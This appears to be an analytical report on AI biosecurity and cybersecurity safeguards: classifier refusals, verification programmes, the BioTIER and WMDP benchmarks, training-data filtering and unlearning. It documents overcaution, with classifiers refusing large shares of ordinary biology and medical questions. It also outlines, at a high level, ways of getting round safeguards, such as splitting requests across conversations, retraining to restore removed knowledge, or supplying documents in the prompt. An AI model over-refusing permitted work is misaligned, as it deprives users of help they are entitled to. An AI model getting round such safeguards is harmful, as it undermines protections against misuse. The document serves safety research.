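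None of this matches Anthropic's launch documents, which described the classifier as a safeguard against dual-use content that could help malicious users. Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that either the classifier was blocking far more than its stated scope or some undescribed safeguard was responsible, and they could not tell which from outside. Anthropic's later statement about blocking almost all biology makes the first explanation much more likely.

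They also contrasted these refusal rates with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, but both can be true. If 3% of all sessions concern biology, a classifier could interrupt every one of them and stay below 5%.

"Almost all biology queries" doesn't describe the results well either, since Fable 5 answered more than four fifths of the questions on the licensing exam. A doctor who had read both of Anthropic's descriptions couldn't have predicted which questions Fable 5 would answer.

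The researchers asked each question only once, so they can't say how stable the refusals were. They also used Anthropic's API, and none of the 1,945 refused questions went to another model. That may have been due to a setting, since The Hacker News (2026) mentions that Anthropic ran one of its own evaluations with Fable 5 set to block instead of falling back. With the fallback on, users would have received answers from Opus to many of the same questions.

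### The August rewrite

Okonkwo and colleagues ran their tests before Anthropic announced a new biology classifier on 7 August 2026. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. They then used it to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

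The new rules are meant to allow questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, along with more of health professionals' clinical work. Fable 5 would therefore probably now answer many of the questions it refused in the study. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

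The 85% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose 1,000 biology requests a day used to trigger a fallback, including 100 that the rule ought to catch, and 150 do now. The new classifier might catch all 100 and wrongly flag 50 harmless requests, or it might catch only 60 and wrongly flag 90. Fallbacks would fall by 85% in both cases. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

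The company has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If dual-use requests still fall back as often as before, both descriptions can be right only if elementary and medical questions made up nearly all the original fallbacks. That would fit the study's results, but the improvement would then be very weak evidence of how the classifier treats research.

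### Four categories of cybersecurity work

Anthropic never tried to block all cybersecurity work, because programmers need to make their own software safer. In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned from the shutdown that followed the US government's June order, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
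|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), writing exploits | Security professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Mostly helps defenders | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
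| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow; most blocks are errors |

The categories depend on who benefits from a task, so the same topic can include both prohibited and benign tasks. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign. Who benefits more isn't always clear. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, but Anthropic prohibits it because it is so common in real attacks. The classifiers don't cover some related subjects, such as ordinary fraud and cheating in games.

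Finding vulnerabilities was the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic argued that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly, and noted that the US government takes the same view. But Anthropic didn't want Fable 5 to find complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. It therefore treated a search as low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw and high-risk if they couldn't.

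This follows the logic of uplift, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. When a user asks Fable 5 to check a program, nobody knows which flaws it contains or whether another model would find them. The baseline also rises whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Under the simpler rule in Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, users may look for vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them. A classifier can apply this rule more easily because a list of flaws and a working attack are different things to request. Requests for penetration testing still go to an Opus model, and so do requests to search for flaws in a compiled program without its source code. A plausible reason for the second restriction is that people who maintain software usually have its source code, while outsiders often don't.

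The drawback is that finding a flaw can be a large part of an attacker's work. Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Someone could therefore use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and get help with the exploit elsewhere.

Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. It presents this as a reduction in false positives, but part of the drop comes from the new, more permissive rule. Blocking a search for an unusual flaw was correct under the July categories but became an error in September. The announcement gives no separate figures for the effects of the rule change and the better classifier.

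### Who is asking

The request "Check whether anyone can get into this clinic's website without a password" is routine from a tester the clinic has hired, but may be the start of a crime if it comes from a stranger. Anthropic writes that the difference in such cases is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The classifier has only the user's word for this, and an attacker can claim to be authorized.

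A verification programme makes a rule depend on who is asking as well as what they ask for. The rule against penetration testing then applies only to those Anthropic hasn't approved. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
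|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

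Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house testing team must supply evidence of its work or qualifications and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level, so a person's identity affects only whether activities in the middle of the scale are allowed.

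Anthropic has a separate programme for life scientists, and approval for cybersecurity doesn't relax the biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

The case for these programmes is that no classifier, however much it improves, can tell two identical requests apart. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for the same penetration test, of whom 990 are professionals and 10 are attackers. With a single rule for everyone, the developer must either refuse the professionals or help the attackers. If it verifies users instead, it might approve 900 of the professionals and only one of the attackers.

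Verification provides less evidence of what an approved person is doing. A qualified tester can attack a system without permission, and a criminal can steal a qualified tester's account. Anthropic therefore requires extra login security and frequent replacement of access keys. It also normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Some security teams may be reluctant to accept this when their conversations describe unrepaired flaws.

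The requirements also favour established organisations. Independent researchers can't apply for the level that covers exploit development. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations could use it. Approved users still have some requests wrongly blocked, because a classifier has to learn a different boundary for each level. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

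A developer can also restrict what users receive, regardless of who they are. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when people get only a specific output, such as a patch, than when they can direct the model themselves. The product Claude Security, for example, scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This approach suits tasks with a predictable result, but a researcher investigating a new kind of attack needs to ask questions that no product was designed to answer.

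### What a learned boundary catches

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the latest public version, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average difference is small, but it is a poor guide to the effect on a virologist whose requests may nearly all go to a weaker model.

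Classifiers of this kind handle paraphrase much better than keyword lists because they learn from many wordings of the same request. The repeat run of the rare-disease test gives some evidence of this, since reframing the same symptoms changed the outcome in only 9.3% of cases. The classifier was consistently wrong in that test, but the same consistency would help it catch a harmful request in new words.

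Harmful requests are harder to catch when someone spreads them over several conversations. The Hacker News reported that Fable 5 complied with none of one outside tester's harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading detection, but each of those requests fitted into a single message, so the result doesn't cover requests that are spread out. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and by default it keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days to do this. This can expose someone who is collecting an answer in pieces, but usually only after they have some of them.

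Anthropic's classifiers check answers as well as requests, so they can stop a conclusion that the user never asked for directly. This seems to have happened in the refusal study. In 39 of the 305 refused questions from the specialist text exams, Fable 5 had already written substantial clinical reasoning when the system blocked it. But a very capable model could still infer something dangerous that the classifier fails to recognise, because the classifier is a smaller system and the result may be unlike anything in its training examples.

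Even the people who write the rule also don't know exactly what the classifier will block. No one could tell from a constitution why two patients with Marfan syndrome got a diagnosis and a third did not. When Anthropic changes a sentence in the document, staff must generate new examples and retrain the classifier before the change takes effect, and retraining may also change what it blocks on subjects the sentence never mentioned. To find out what it now blocks, they have to test it with questions that experts have already sorted into permitted and forbidden.

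## Defining dangerous biology by example: the BioTIER benchmark

Questions that experts have sorted into permitted and forbidden can test a classifier, but they can also define what is forbidden. Suppose a film studio doesn't want its chatbot to give away the ending of a murder mystery. Nobody at the studio can write a satisfactory rule about what counts as a spoiler, so a few people who have seen the film write some questions the chatbot should refuse, such as "Who poisoned the duke?", and some it should answer, such as "Who plays the duke?" With enough of these questions, the studio can score any chatbot, and developers will try to raise their scores. In practice, "spoiler" then means whatever resembles the forbidden questions.

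### Stand-in questions about weapons

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. This one contains thousands of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists first described how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions that such a person would face. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

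WMDP measures a model's knowledge, not its refusals. A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the specialists wrote proxy questions about knowledge that leads up to those facts, lies close to them or forms one component of them. The studio would face the same problem with a public test, since a question asking who the poisoner is, with the right answer marked, would spoil the film. It could instead ask who inherits the duke's house, because a chatbot that can answer this has probably also learned the ending.

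Li and colleagues checked this assumption with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two open-weight models scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. This supports the use of proxies, though both models were small by current standards.

A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP also has no questions about permitted knowledge. It can show researchers whether they have removed a subject from a model, but not how much of the neighbouring science the model should keep.

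### BioTIER's three sets

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released BioTIER in July 2026. The benchmark measures whether a model answers 542 prompts, which cover both dangerous and benign biology.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
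| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first two sets make up the restricted part, which has 398 prompts. The third includes ordinary biology, but 60 of its prompts are "close to boundary", meaning they ask for harmless or widely known information about risky subjects. The film equivalent would be "Does the story have a twist?" These prompts contribute most to defining the boundary, because a model can't get them right by avoiding the whole subject.

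Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and stayed in the set only if the reviewers agreed on it. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases experts disagree on, where a developer most needs guidance.

Marshall and colleagues varied the wording so that a model could not do well by spotting alarming words. Some prompts make a direct request, and others embed it in a description of a research project. Their length ranges from one sentence to several paragraphs, and their tone from casual to academic. They may ask for a procedure, an explanation, health advice or help with a failed experiment. Some restricted prompts name no organism, and some permitted ones mention frightening subjects.

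The permitted prompts are still generally shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so a model could gain points by refusing long, practical requests whatever their subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by arranging its 141 prompts in 47 groups of three that share a task and differ only in biological risk.

### How 52 models scored

Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller models then judged by majority vote whether each reply contained the specific information requested. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and general remarks without the requested detail counted as a refusal.

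The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the restricted prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, while the best open-weight model refused only 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. A model can be strict without refusing that many permitted prompts, since most of the others near the top for correct refusals still answered over 85% of them.

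SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the wrongful refusals to errors of judgement about borderline prompts. The counts mostly support this. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 permitted prompts in at least seven of ten attempts, and 23 of them were borderline. Those 23 made up 38% of the borderline prompts, while the other 10 made up 12% of the rest. Even so, a biology student would probably switch to a different model if it refused one in eight of their ordinary questions.

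The score for restricted prompts also depends on a policy choice. A model that refused the whole catastrophe set and answered the whole dual-use set would score 63% (249 of 398). It would be applying its developer's policy perfectly if the developer believed that the public should have access to dual-use research. Another model could get the same score by answering about 37% of the prompts in each set. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, kept the labels of several biology datasets separate because they "encode different judgments", and warned that such labels "are not policy truth".

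BioTIER doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A model that answers a restricted prompt badly gets the same mark as one that gives expert help, so the score sets an upper limit on what a user could obtain and does not measure uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) confirmed that novices in the laboratory trial often got wrong answers from LLMs. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, which brings the limit closer to the real effect.

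### Scores that change after release

Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models again on 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the restricted prompts, up from 45.5%. The refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. The four models' scores on permitted prompts changed by no more than about two points.

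Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had before. Google had apparently changed which requests were refused by adding or tightening that filter, without releasing a new model.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to those of Claude Fable 5.1, answered 37.3% of the permitted prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. It refused about 99% of the restricted prompts both times. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%.

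Errors at the edge of risk can't fully explain the October result for Opus 5.5, which refused about 90 of the 144 permitted prompts. Only 60 of the permitted prompts were close to the boundary, so at least 30 or so of the refusals must have concerned ordinary biology. The quick improvement suggests that much of this blocking added no safety, at least against the dangers BioTIER covers.

### Different lines at different developers

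Only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts (2.5%) drew refusals from all 52 models in at least seven of ten attempts, and only four did so in every attempt. These figures overstate the disagreement among today's leading developers, because the 52 include old and small models with few safeguards, and one permissive model is enough to exclude a prompt from the count. But leading developers also disagree about what kind of question is dangerous. Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions, while recent models from OpenAI and Google mainly refused practical ones.

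*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, gives an everyday example. The researcher asked six models a molecular biologist's question about how a technique for preparing clinical samples works. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. One question can't show how often this happens, but a scientist who meets such a refusal can get the answer elsewhere within minutes.

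Someone with bad intentions can use several models. Marshall and colleagues calculated how many restricted prompts a person could get answered this way. The most permissive model alone answered about 95%, and adding more models raised the total only to 97.5%. Access therefore depends almost entirely on the weakest rule that any developer applies, and a strict developer can answer fewer of these prompts without changing the total much.

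The strict developer's rule still matters if its model gives better answers than the others. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. On that estimate, a rule that only the leading developer applies withholds its model's extra ability for a few months, until a permissive model catches up. BioTIER doesn't grade the answers, so it can't be used to measure how much harm that delay prevents.

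SecureBio wants developers to agree on a minimum set of subjects that every model refuses, with BioTIER as a common reference. Use of BioTIER is spreading. SecureBio included it in its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). A shared standard would make it harder to find a permissive model, but only if the developers of open-weight models adopt it too. It would also spread any mistake in the examples to every developer, a danger that Marshall and colleagues acknowledge.

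### Learning the examples or the principle

A model trained on a set of examples may learn the wrong rule from them. The studio's chatbot could learn to refuse any message that contains "poisoned" or "duke". It would then score well on the studio's questions but still tell a customer which character is in prison in the last scene.

SecureBio guards against this by giving the prompts only to developers and verified researchers who request them, and by withholding some from everyone. If a model does much better on the prompts its developer has seen than on the hidden ones, it has probably memorised them. To find an error that the specialists made throughout, a developer needs examples from people who worked separately from them, because the hidden prompts would contain the same error.

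*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a set of research tasks, with 61 that are routine and 46 that deliberately conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a post about the same benchmark, reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Safeguards that had learned the principle would refuse the hazardous tasks more often. The concealment makes this a harder test than BioTIER's, but it shows that a high score on openly worded questions may not carry over to disguised ones.

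Mahato found a simpler version of the problem in an experimental filter that checked answers. The filter relied heavily on an answer's layout, and removing a single layout cue changed more than a third of its decisions.

A definition by example can handle paraphrase well because it can include any number of wordings. BioTIER varies the style and framing of its prompts, but Marshall and colleagues tested only English prompts and left out deliberate attempts to get around safeguards.

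A bigger gap is that BioTIER treats every prompt as a separate conversation, so a model could get full marks and still give away restricted information across its answers to ten harmless-looking questions. SecureBio plans to add longer conversations, but its specialists would then have to label whole sequences and decide at which question the model should have stopped. There are far more possible sequences than single questions, so any set of examples would cover a much smaller share of them.

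A model's ability to infer dangerous information is less of a problem when the user asks for that information directly. BioTIER labels the prompt, so a restricted prompt stays restricted whether the model remembers the answer or works it out. But specialists can write prompts only about dangers they have thought of. If a model works out a new danger while answering a permitted question, BioTIER will count the answer as correct.

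## Removing a subject from a model's training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a subject at all by filtering its training data, which means removing text about that subject. The forbidden subject is then, in effect, whatever the filter removes. The filter may be a list of words, a classifier or both, and it has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, far more than experts could read.

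Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because it is one of the few safeguards that their users can't simply switch off.

### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a filter for biology related to weapons. They took their definition of the subject from the WMDP benchmark and a collection of 24,453 documents that goes with it. The filter has three steps:

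1. A language model reads the collection and extracts key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searches every training document for those terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. A classifier reads the rest and removes those that score above a cut-off. It had learned from 198,184 documents, including weapons-related and ordinary biology that experts had labelled.

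Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about beekeeping. Documents are flagged if they contain at least two terms from a list that includes "hive", "queen" and "smoker" (the device that calms bees), and a classifier then decides which of them to remove. An article that calls an office "a hive of activity" contains only one term, so it stays. A beekeeping manual contains all three, and the classifier removes it. A biography of a queen who was a heavy smoker contains two, but the classifier should keep it because it isn't about bees. Because the classifier runs only on flagged documents, it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

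O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier less than this design suggests. For the main stage of training, on 500 billion tokens (word fragments), they filtered with the list alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents and would have removed the queen's biography too. They used the classifier only for a shorter final stage, and only in one version of the filter. In that stage, the list alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%.

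Even the classifier flags a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier catches 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

A word list also misses paraphrases that avoid its terms. A thousand documents with one listed term each will all pass, though together they may teach much of the subject. The filter can be no better than the definition behind it, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to settle which biology should count as dangerous.

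### What the filtered models lost and kept

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them on WMDP's biology questions. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. In one version, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In another, the model never saw the four options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did somewhat better on multiple choice, though still worse than the unfiltered model.

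The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. But the retraining used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and it took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think the harder part for an attacker would be collecting good text, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

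The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, because they had lost certain facts but could still understand text.

O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find a document for the model could also read it without the model's help. That is a good answer when the document states the fact plainly, but a weaker one when the document is so technical that the person needs the model to explain it. The model's ability to use documents it is given weakens filtering, but it can also be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could train a filtered model and connect it to a library of the missing material only for trusted users.

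The researchers also tried to make the models more ignorant of the subject by adding false statements about it to the training text, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Finer ways to draw the line

Removing whole documents is imprecise. If a long novel has one page on how to keep bees, the filter has to remove the whole novel or keep the page. Keeping it may matter, because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages.

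Three later projects tried to be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of documents. Shilov and colleagues directed the unwanted knowledge into a small set of parameters that they could later delete. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered documents and also trained the model against the subject at regular intervals.

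All three used harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford explain that they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine and tried to preserve biology.

| Project | Largest model | Subject removed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | The model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation (about 1/30 when they removed whole documents) |
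| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | Restoring the subject took seven times as much retraining as after unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Restoring the subject took 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone |

A classifier that selects single tokens for removal has to judge each one in context, since "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford therefore use a classifier that processes the text on both sides of a word. They also wanted it to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just the medical noun. In the version with the strongest result, a placeholder replaces each removed token, and the model still trains on the rest of the sentence.

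The researchers' largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology. But when the researchers deliberately made the classifier slightly less accurate, filtering became much less effective. A stricter cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then loses more knowledge of other subjects.

Shilov and colleagues designed their method to tolerate such mistakes. They reserve a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. When the model learns from a document labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it learns from a document labelled as harmless, those parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

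Unlabelled documents can change any parameter, but those on the unwanted subject mostly change the reserved ones, because the model already handles the subject there. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The final model learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as it would normally have learned from 965,000.

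In the Wikipedia experiment, the method withstood exactly as much retraining as a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology, but it left the model with more knowledge of those three related subjects. Training with the method took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Glarou and Jaggi start with an ordinary document filter, which removes the most medical 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 normal training steps, they train the model for one step in the opposite direction on some of the highly medical documents they removed, which makes it worse at predicting them. The largest model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to match an unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

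The larger of the two numbers is only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within the amount of retraining they tried. By the end of that retraining, their own method had also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions.

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens of retraining here but held up after 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. The models and the amounts of text removed also differed, so the retraining figures are useful only for comparing methods within the same experiment.

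Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for weapons. It is a huge subject with its own vocabulary, which gives a classifier many cues. The dangerous part of virology is much smaller and shares nearly all its words with the harmless part. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that dual-use information is hard to filter correctly. They suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. Shilov and colleagues' method could produce both from a single training run, because the model is complete until someone deletes the reserved parameters.

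### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a subject. It is much cheaper than training a new model, and the developer can do it after discovering a problem. One widely used method, RMU, changes the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces near-random internal activity, while other text produces the usual activity.

These changes are easy to reverse. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge after 50 steps of retraining, compared with 350 for their own method. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they retrained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents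 could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Retraining on the same articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, which suggests that the knowledge was missing and not just suppressed.

Unlike filtered models, models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods protected models better than either did alone, but none of the models withstood being both retrained and given documents.

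Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, reject both filtering and unlearning because, they argue, a model needs to know the dangerous material to recognise which questions to refuse. They put a marker in front of hazardous sentences in the training text, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker, so the public gets refusals.

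In the main test, on a model with 14 billion parameters, the score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on general and ordinary biology tests fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model on refusals without the marked answers lowered the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but also lowered the other average to 47.9%. That version refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the version with the marker.

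This result seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, without refusing more non-medical questions. But those models only had to tell medicine from everything else, and a subject filtered out of their training data may have been easy to recognise. They were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. Lee and colleagues' models had to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology, and some knowledge of a subject seems to help with distinctions within it.

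The method is of little use for an open-weight model because it keeps all the dangerous knowledge in the parameters and relies on the company to control how people use them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not make freely available models more capable of such attacks.

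*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

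Moonshot removed the material that most obviously teaches a model to exploit flaws, and the released model failed twice as many tasks as a version trained with that material (19% against 9.5%). But the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the new model still learned to exploit far more flaws than its predecessor.

One explanation is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming ability. Someone has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it will behave in unusual conditions, write a program and fix it when it fails. Ordinary software work teaches all of this. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A developer who removed enough programming material to prevent hacking would probably have a model few programmers wanted.

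Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have kept some hacking knowledge from its predecessor. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The 81% therefore isn't the score of a model that never read about cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks, so most of the increase must have come from the later training, which supports the first explanation.

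In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering training data worked well against scientific facts but not against toxic language. They proposed that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. If so, it is better suited to removing knowledge of a particular software flaw than the ability to find new ones.

Moonshot met its own aim because DeepSeek's model already solved more of the tasks. That success reflects the competition more than the model's safety. If Moonshot had aimed to keep hacking ability at the level of Kimi K3, it would have missed by almost 48 percentage points.

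### Facts that no document states

A filter can remove only information that the training documents state explicitly. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a fact that none of its training documents stated. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on statements of the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No document gave the place's real name or described it in any other way.

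The researchers then asked what City 50337 was. The model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and local food, without having any of the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning. A filter designed to hide the identity of City 50337 would have found no document to remove, because each one gave only a distance.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. After training on pairs of numbers linked by a hidden rule, such as "add 14", models could write the rule as a line of code. GPT-3.5 did better when trained on the examples than when given them all in its prompt.

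The results were unreliable, and the model never learned some of the rules. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to be able to piece together anything dangerous in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both models attempted, and the researchers expected larger models to do better.

A commenter on a summary of the experiments gave a less alarming interpretation. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, so training only had to link a new name to it. Inferring a fact that is absent from all of a model's training data could be much harder. Another commenter replied that a model could use each inferred idea to infer the next, and so build up knowledge that appears nowhere in its training data. The experiments don't settle this, because all the hidden answers were things the models could already describe.

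They also come from models that are now several generations old. Claude Mythos 5's predictions of unpublished results on a gene therapy virus are closer to the harder case, because the model couldn't have been relabeling an answer it had read. Those predictions make it risky to assume that a capable model can't reconstruct a subject that a developer has deliberately removed, though they don't show how often one can.

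### Recalling, reading and deriving

A model can arrive at the same fact in several ways, and filtering affects each differently. Suppose a developer removes every document that says water boils at about 70°C at the top of Mount Everest.

| How the model gets the answer | Example | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls it | It repeats a figure from a mountaineering guide in its training data | Prevents this if it catches nearly every copy |
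| Reads it | A user pastes the guide into the prompt | None |
| Derives it during training | It learns from hundreds of climbers' diaries that mention cooking times at different heights | Prevents this only if it also removes the diaries |
| Derives it while answering | It calculates the figure from the air pressure and the laws of physics | Prevents this only if it also removes the physics |

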